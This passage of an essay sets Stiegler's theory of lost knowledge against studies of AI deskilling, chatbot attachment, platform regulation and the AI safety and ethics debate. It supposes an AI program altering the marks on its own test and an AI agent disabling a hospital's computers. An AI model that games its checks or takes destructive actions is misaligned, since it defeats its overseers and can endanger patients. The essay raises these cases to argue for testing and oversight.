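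These experiments support the claim that people learn less when the assistant does the part of the task they need to practise, which is narrower than Alombert's claim about delegation in general. In the Turkish experiment, most practice conversations with the unrestricted tutor included a request for a solution, whereas fewer than 40 per cent of the people who used Maier and colleagues' plain assistant ever asked for a full answer. Maier and colleagues also cite a trial in which an AI tutor that followed good teaching practice outperformed active learning in class. Stiegler's test, whether people end up able to do more themselves, fits these findings better than a general suspicion of chatbots does.

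### Whether the loss lasts

Alombert supports her claim about dependence with *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 preprint by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT. They asked 54 adults to write essays in three twenty-minute sessions over four months, using ChatGPT, a search engine or no aid. Those who used ChatGPT were worse at recalling quotations from their own essays, and scalp recordings of electrical activity (EEG) showed weaker connectivity between their brain regions. Eighteen people returned for another session, in which they switched conditions. Nine of them went from ChatGPT to writing unaided, and their brain activity still differed from what the researchers expected of practised unaided writers. Kosmyna and colleagues called the effect "cognitive debt".

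The MIT study is weak evidence of a lasting loss. The brain may do less only while a machine does part of the writing, and nine people in a single session cannot show that anyone has become unable to write alone. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) also criticized the study's small sample, EEG analysis, limited transparency and inconsistencies in its reported results. Alombert noted that the study was a preprint, but she went well beyond its evidence in concluding that people who keep delegating expression to AI can no longer do without it.

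A study of doctors provides better evidence that people can lose a skill they already have. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, who look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* reports that after the centres introduced AI assistance, the doctors' detection rate in examinations without it fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. It also involved AI that detects adenomas, not AI that writes text. The figures do not show whether the doctors would recover after a few weeks of unaided work.

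*PAUSE* (2026) analyzes 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. It reports that after ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI could solve for them, and later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they remembered. This suggests that gaps in students' learning can persist, but the comparison was not randomized, and it does not show a decline in their general ability to reason.

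Jolakoski and colleagues reviewed this literature while building a mathematical model of how human and machine abilities might develop together. They know of no multi-year record of people's abilities under sustained AI use, and they treat irreversible decline as a hypothesis. Their model can produce decline or improvement, depending on values they varied rather than estimated from data. It therefore shows only that a lasting decline is possible under certain assumptions.

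### The objection from Plato

Critics of these worries often point out that Plato's Thamus said much the same about writing, and that civilization survived. *Automation and Loss of Knowledge*, an essay in the *Electronic Book Review* that draws on Stiegler, replies that nobody has shown Thamus was wrong. People gained a great deal from writing, but there is no definite way to measure whether their memory suffered. Even if Thamus was wrong, that would not make every later worry wrong. The essay also takes from Stiegler the idea that a loss of knowledge leads to proletarianization unless people put the time and energy they save into new kinds of knowledge.

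The first part of this reply weakens both sides, because if nobody can measure the loss, nobody can cite it as a warning either. The condition about reinvestment is more useful. Hui mentions an argument by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, that people no longer need to learn programming because AI lets anyone do it, and would do better to learn physics. If they did learn physics, the exchange might be good. But the developers who used AI in Shen and Tamkin's study learned less and saved no significant time, so on average they had no spare time to reinvest.

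The evidence from workplaces looks more favourable. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) cites field research in which customer-support agents resolved problems faster with a language model, and the least experienced gained most. Faster work does not by itself show that the agents used the time saved to learn anything.

Using writing also requires more understanding than using a chatbot. A reader must learn to read, and a written proof is of little use to someone who does not follow it, whereas a chatbot can give a finished answer to a person who understands none of it. Thamus's prediction that people would seem to know more than they did has some support in the case of chatbots. Maier and colleagues note that the Turkish students with unrestricted access did not recognize that their later performance had suffered. The objection shows that a society can lose one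 skill and still be better off overall, but it gives no reason to expect this to happen by itself.

### Who gains from the loss

The claim that deskilling serves the owners of AI has a plausible mechanism. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) describes a possible cycle in which employers replace professional jobs with lower-paid work checking a model's output. The workers' corrections then improve the company's model, while the workers lose bargaining power and may take the blame when the system fails. This comes closest to Marx's factory, since the workers' skill passes into a machine that somebody else owns. The paper describes what may happen and does not measure wages or profits.

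*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* treats the decline of Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions, as evidence that generative AI reduces public knowledge sharing. If programmers now ask a chatbot instead, the exchange stays between them and the company that runs it, so other programmers cannot read or correct it. That could benefit the company even if no individual programmer became less skilled.

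However, companies encourage learning as well as dependence. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer learning modes that ask guiding questions. Users have to choose these modes, and Maier and colleagues suggest that general-purpose assistants could instead give feedback by default. The claim about owners mostly lacks the evidence it needs, such as evidence about whether companies would accept less use of their products in return for more capable users.

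In the journal *Radical Philosophy*, Manche argues that Stiegler could not have supplied this evidence because he treated proletarianization, rather than capitalism, as the problem. The French translation of Marx's footnote on the history of technology encouraged him to see machines as the source of social relations, whereas in the German they are clearly a means of uncovering those relations. Stiegler therefore explained the stages of capitalism by inventions and neglected profit. For instance, he traced the industrial revolution to James Watt's meeting with the entrepreneur Matthew Boulton and overlooked the cheap labour that helped steam replace water power.

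Manche sees the same weakness in Stiegler's project in Plaine Commune. The telecoms company Orange and the software company Dassault Systèmes helped pay for research posts there and, according to Manche, got guaranteed market shares in return. Manche concludes that Stiegler wanted to improve capitalism rather than end it. The article is less reliable on automation. Manche considers self-driving vehicles very unlikely in our lifetimes, but Waymo already runs a paid driverless taxi service in several US cities.

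Alombert partly answers the charge of ignoring capitalism by arguing that algorithmic technology becomes a poison when private companies develop it for profit in ways that harm the public. But this gives ownership too much weight. Both tutors in the Turkish experiment ran on GPT-4, a model from one private company, and only the unrestricted one lowered students' exam results. A ministry of education that gave every pupil a publicly owned chatbot that simply gave answers could expect the same poor results.

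Manche is right that a theory of lost knowledge does not explain who profits from the loss. But knowing who profits does not explain why one AI tutor harms learning and another does not. Ownership matters most for which tutor reaches the classroom and whether anyone checks what pupils can do without it.

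## Platform power, AI regulation and the dispute with AI safety

The company that supplies a school's chatbot may influence what pupils read, whom they confide in and what they come to want. Stiegler approached this kind of power through algorithmic governmentality, Rouvroy and Berns's term for steering people's behaviour by processing data. He had in mind search engines and social networks, which sort what other people have written, whereas a chatbot generates its own replies.

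### From attention to attachment

A recommendation feed uses what similar people have watched to predict what a user will watch next, and the user's response then shapes the next prediction. In their conversation of June 2026, Alombert and colleagues discuss how far chatbots continue this practice. Alombert describes a similar loop, though she does not use the term "algorithmic governmentality" there. Both kinds of system calculate probabilities from masses of data and tend to give people back their own opinions. But she thinks the commercial aim has shifted. Feeds belong to an economy of attention, in which platforms keep people watching and sell their time to advertisers. Chatbots are creating an economy of attachment, in which companies profit from a person's bond with the product.

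Alombert contrasts such predictions with weather forecasts. A forecast does not cause the storm, but a writer who accepts a program's suggested ending to a sentence helps make the program's prediction true. Chatbots also have an emotional pull. Alombert would stop them from using the first person, because even the statement "I am not a human" suggests a self by using "I". A chatbot is available at any hour and requires no patience from its user. Other people disagree and misunderstand, and getting on with them takes social knowledge that someone who confides only in a chatbot may stop practising.

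Some early evidence fits this account. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) describes a survey of 529 members of Chinese online communities in which emotional attachment predicted addiction to generative AI better than absorption in using it did. It also describes a four-week study of nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users in which those who spent more time with it were lonelier and saw less of other people, though this may be because lonely people used it more.

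In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for exchanges that could weaken people's control over their own lives, for instance by confirming a user's belief that they were being persecuted. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, though the rate was much higher when people discussed relationships or lifestyle. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to weaken their control. This supports Alombert's suspicion that a company can please people while weakening them, although the study measured potential harm, not actual harm.

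The economic half of her argument is weaker. A feed that shows adverts earns more the longer people use it. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions at a flat price earns nothing extra from longer conversations and has to pay for the computing they use. It still has a reason to encourage attachment, because it gains when subscribers keep paying, but it has less reason to encourage constant use.

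Rouvroy's concept of algorithmic governmentality also fits chatbots only partly. She described a form of power that avoids addressing people, but a chatbot gives its users reasons, and they can ask for better ones. Users usually cannot ask why the company trained it to prefer one kind of answer, so the concept describes a chatbot's design better than its conversations.

### Wikipedia and Tournesol

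As a remedy, Alombert proposes contributory technology, in which users help judge content. On Wikipedia, contributors do all the judging under public rules, and no program decides which account of an event is right.

Tournesol, a video recommender directed by the mathematician Lê Nguyen Hoang, goes further and uses an algorithm for the ranking itself. Members of the public rate videos on criteria such as the clarity and reliability of the information, the importance of the subject and the credentials of their creators. The algorithm recommends videos based on these ratings, whereas a commercial feed would use what people watch most.

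Tournesol calculates no less than a commercial feed, but it uses different data. It relies on people's considered ratings of videos rather than their viewing time, which may include time they didn't mean to spend watching. In *Bifurquer* (2020), which Alombert quotes, Stiegler and his co-authors asked for algorithms of this kind, which help people to interpret and deliberate instead of only extracting data from them.

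However, Tournesol relies on volunteers for its ratings. They may differ from the general public, and a political group could organize its members to vote. Tournesol also competes with feeds that recommend videos people tend to finish, which are easier to enjoy after work.

This remedy applies to feeds, and chatbots have no obvious equivalent. When Lemoine asked whether AI could exist in an entirely different form, Alombert answered that she had other algorithmic technologies in mind, not a different version of today's conversational AI. She favours small, specialized models for tasks that people have decided together to automate. She also helped develop a tool that searches recordings for a word and takes the researcher to the moment it is spoken. The researcher still has to listen and interpret. But the tool can't help someone with a difficult letter as a chatbot can, so her proposal depends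 on people giving up something they find useful.

### Influence on policy

These ideas have entered French policy debate partly through Alombert, a former member of the Conseil national du numérique, which advised the government on digital matters. With the council, she worked on a proposal for "algorithmic pluralism", which would require commercial social networks to admit outside recommendation algorithms. TikTok, for example, would no longer be alone in choosing what its users see. According to Alombert, two reports later took up the proposal, one from the États généraux de l'information, a national consultation on the news media, and one from the parliamentary inquiry into TikTok.

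This is one participant's account of two recommendations, neither of which is a law. It is weaker still as evidence of Stiegler's influence, because people can support competition between recommender systems without relying on his theory of memory. The free-expression organization Article 19 supports a related plan to unbundle social networks.

Alombert's ideas for chatbots are at an earlier stage. The European Union's Digital Services Act restricts deceptive interfaces, and she suggests treating a chatbot's use of "I" as deceptive. She and the economist Gaël Giraud have also proposed that AI companies pay into a common fund for contributory platforms. The official measures closest to her worry about attachment come from China. Chalkidis and Søgaard report that China's internet regulator has announced interim rules on humanlike AI services, including limits on usage time and assessments of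 mental risk.

### The pause letter and the end of the world

AI safety is research and policy aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems, including misuse and loss of human control. Its best-known public appeal is the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments", whose signatories included Elon Musk and AI experts. The letter warned of "digital minds" and asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

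Alombert regards "digital minds" as mythology. She cites the philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who in 1958 criticized people for imagining robots as human doubles with souls. She also quotes his teacher Georges Canguilhem, who said in 1980 that advertisers had turned phrases such as "artificial brain" into propaganda that hid decision makers behind an anonymous machine. Alombert does not deny that AI is dangerous, but she thinks the letter poses the problem badly, because people face an industrial revolution in mental work, led by companies, rather than the arrival of a new kind of mind.

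Her criticism of the phrase is reasonable, but the letter did not hide the companies' role, since it told them to stop. The myth is more misleading when a company blames "the AI" for a decision its managers made.

Hui traces the fear of machines to religion. He begins with Karl Löwith's *Meaning in History* (1949), which treats modern philosophies of history as secular versions of the biblical belief that history moves towards a final end. Hui finds the same pattern in visions of robot revolt, and he argues that technological optimists and cultural pessimists both end up imagining an apocalypse. He then cites Hans Blumenberg's objection that Löwith misses what is new in modern ideas by treating them as disguised theology. Hui thinks that apocalyptic imagery similarly hides what is new about AI. He would suspend the habit of picturing machines as humans rather than the development of AI.

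A belief can have religious origins and still be true. Hui says that climate collapse feeds the apocalyptic imagination, yet he wants fighting climate change to be a top priority. He also observes that trains, cars and planes once caused great fear, but few people now expect them to get out of control. His account of AI weakens the comparison with AI, because he insists that ChatGPT is a recursive machine and differs in kind from mechanical ones.

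Safety researchers can also reply that a system without consciousness or a soul can still be dangerous if it has a badly specified goal, the means to act on it and nobody able to stop it in time. If a company tells a program to raise its score on a test and gives it access to the computer that marks the test, the program may change the marks. The damage is the same whether or not the program experiences anything. Alombert's point about hidden decision makers would still apply, since people gave the program its task and its access.

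Computer scientists have a similar dispute among themselves. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, contrast safety researchers, who treat alignment as a problem of control, with ethics researchers, who ask whose interests a system serves. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations in 6,442 conference papers were between researchers from the same group.

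Alombert is closer to the ethics camp. She warns that people would have to agree on values before anyone could align AI with them, and that a chatbot faithful to its maker's values may still be unsuitable for a teenager. She points out that drug companies study side effects before selling a medicine widely, and asks why digital companies do not. Safety researchers also want tests before release, but mostly for dangerous abilities and disobedience, whereas she is asking about the effects of ordinary use.

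### Lost skill as a safety problem

Chalkidis and Søgaard tried to measure how much attention AI researchers pay to such effects. In May 2026 they reported a keyword search of titles and abstracts from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Of about 18,000 papers from 2025, only ten concerned threats to cognition and mental health, and none concerned deskilling. More than 2,000 concerned AI safety in some form.

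The search was crude because there were too many papers to check by hand. The keywords for deskilling were "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation", so the search would miss a paper called *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* if its abstract contained none of them. Research on lost skill also appears outside these conferences. The study of Polish endoscopists, for example, was published in a medical journal. The count is therefore good evidence that technical conferences neglect deskilling, but not that research as a whole does. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that developers focus on harms they can identify in a single answer, such as a slur, while damage to a person's abilities may emerge only over many conversations.

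By November 2026, researchers at Google were making a similar criticism. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) explain that when developers train chatbots, they rely heavily on people's immediate reactions to answers. If people prefer answers that spare them effort, training will favour those answers, even if a year of them would leave those people less capable. Denton and colleagues want developers to consider effects over months and years. Their article sets out an agenda and does not report a chatbot trained this way.

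Their criticism complicates the case for contributory technology, because chatbots, like Tournesol, already learn from human judgments. But asking people to judge achieves little if the question is too narrow. People who compare two chatbot answers choose the one that seems better at that moment, whereas Tournesol's users apply public criteria and consider what others should see.

Many platforms adopted longer-term measures for their recommendation feeds after realizing that clicks were a poor guide to what people valued, but these measures mostly recorded whether users came back. Someone who can no longer write without a chatbot will also come back, so applying this measure to chatbots would count dependence as success. A better measure would test what people can do unaided, which is also what Stiegler's theory requires. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that this raises the problem of paternalism.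 For example, someone who wants a letter to the tax office may not want to get better at writing one.

Neither Chalkidis and Søgaard nor Denton and colleagues cite Stiegler. They reached similar concerns through psychology, education research and the history of social media, so the resemblance is not a sign of his influence.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, come closest to Stiegler's concern with work and institutions, though their discussion of related research does not mention him. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests as well as they do partly because people have some deliberate control over them, through voting and choosing what to buy. These systems have also always needed people. Companies need workers, whose wages make them customers. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers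 might refuse an order. Even a destructive ideology needs enough living followers to spread it.

If AI can do this work better or more cheaply, competition will push companies and governments to replace people, and those that refuse will fall behind. People as a whole could lose their influence even if every AI system does what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with states that rely on oil revenue, which can ignore taxpayers more easily because they depend on them less.

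Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism close to proletarianization. When people expect machines to take over a task, employers and students invest less in learning it, which makes the takeover more likely. But people can lose influence without losing knowledge, or lose knowledge and keep their influence. A translator may keep all her skill and lose every client, while an executive may approve decisions that he no longer understands. Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly about people in the translator's position, while Stiegler also worried about people in the executive's.

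Stiegler expected automation to undermine the economy because people without wages cannot buy what machines produce. Kulveit and colleagues instead describe an economy that could keep growing as it shifted from serving human customers to meeting the needs of AI systems. This growth might hide a problem that a collapse would make obvious.

The philosopher Gerald Moore fairly criticized Stiegler for being so certain of collapse. Falling wages might cause a crisis, but governments could replace some of the lost income, and investment in computing could replace some of the lost demand. The gradual scenario also makes a questionable assumption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts combine uninterrupted technical progress with a steady loss of human power. Voters who are losing their livelihoods might interrupt that progress while they still can.

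Kulveit and colleagues also raise a difficulty for Stiegler's contributory income. If a government pays its citizens out of AI profits, they depend on the government while it no longer depends on them. An income tied to developing and using one's abilities could preserve knowledge, but it would give people no power over whoever paid it.

### Dangers, causes and remedies compared

Losing control of AI, losing human knowledge and losing human influence are different enough dangers that preventing one could leave the others in place. If an AI system did all intellectual work and always obeyed, someone who worried only about losing control of machines would have little to fear from it. Stiegler's readers would still expect people to lose knowledge, and Kulveit and colleagues would still expect them to lose influence. If an AI agent disabled a hospital's computers, patients could die even though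 no doctor had lost any skill, and Stiegler's concepts offer little help in preventing this.

The accounts also differ over who or what is responsible, which affects policy. Researchers who study control look for faults in how developers specify goals and test systems, and for people who misuse those systems. Alombert blames near-monopolies and their business models, so she wants a greater variety of technologies and providers. Kulveit and colleagues blame competition, which pushes even reluctant companies to replace people. Breaking up a dominant AI company might therefore give users better alternatives but also increase the pressure to automate.

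The remedies are easier to combine. Contributory platforms let people practise judgment, but they do not restrain dangerous AI agents. That requires testing, restricted access and a way to shut the agents down. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing AI revenue to support human participation. They admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping people's gradual loss of influence, and that countries that limit AI may fall behind those that do not.

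Stiegler's concern matters most to AI safety where humans oversee AI systems. Denton and colleagues note that people need expertise to supervise AI, and that heavy use of AI may erode it. A law that requires a doctor or an official to approve an AI system's decisions does not protect anyone if that person cannot recognize a bad one. Institutions that rely on human approval should therefore make people practise without the system and test whether they can still catch its mistakes. In the conversation with Alombert and colleagues, Verdier cites a precedent from the French navy, whose officers begin their training on a sailing ship.
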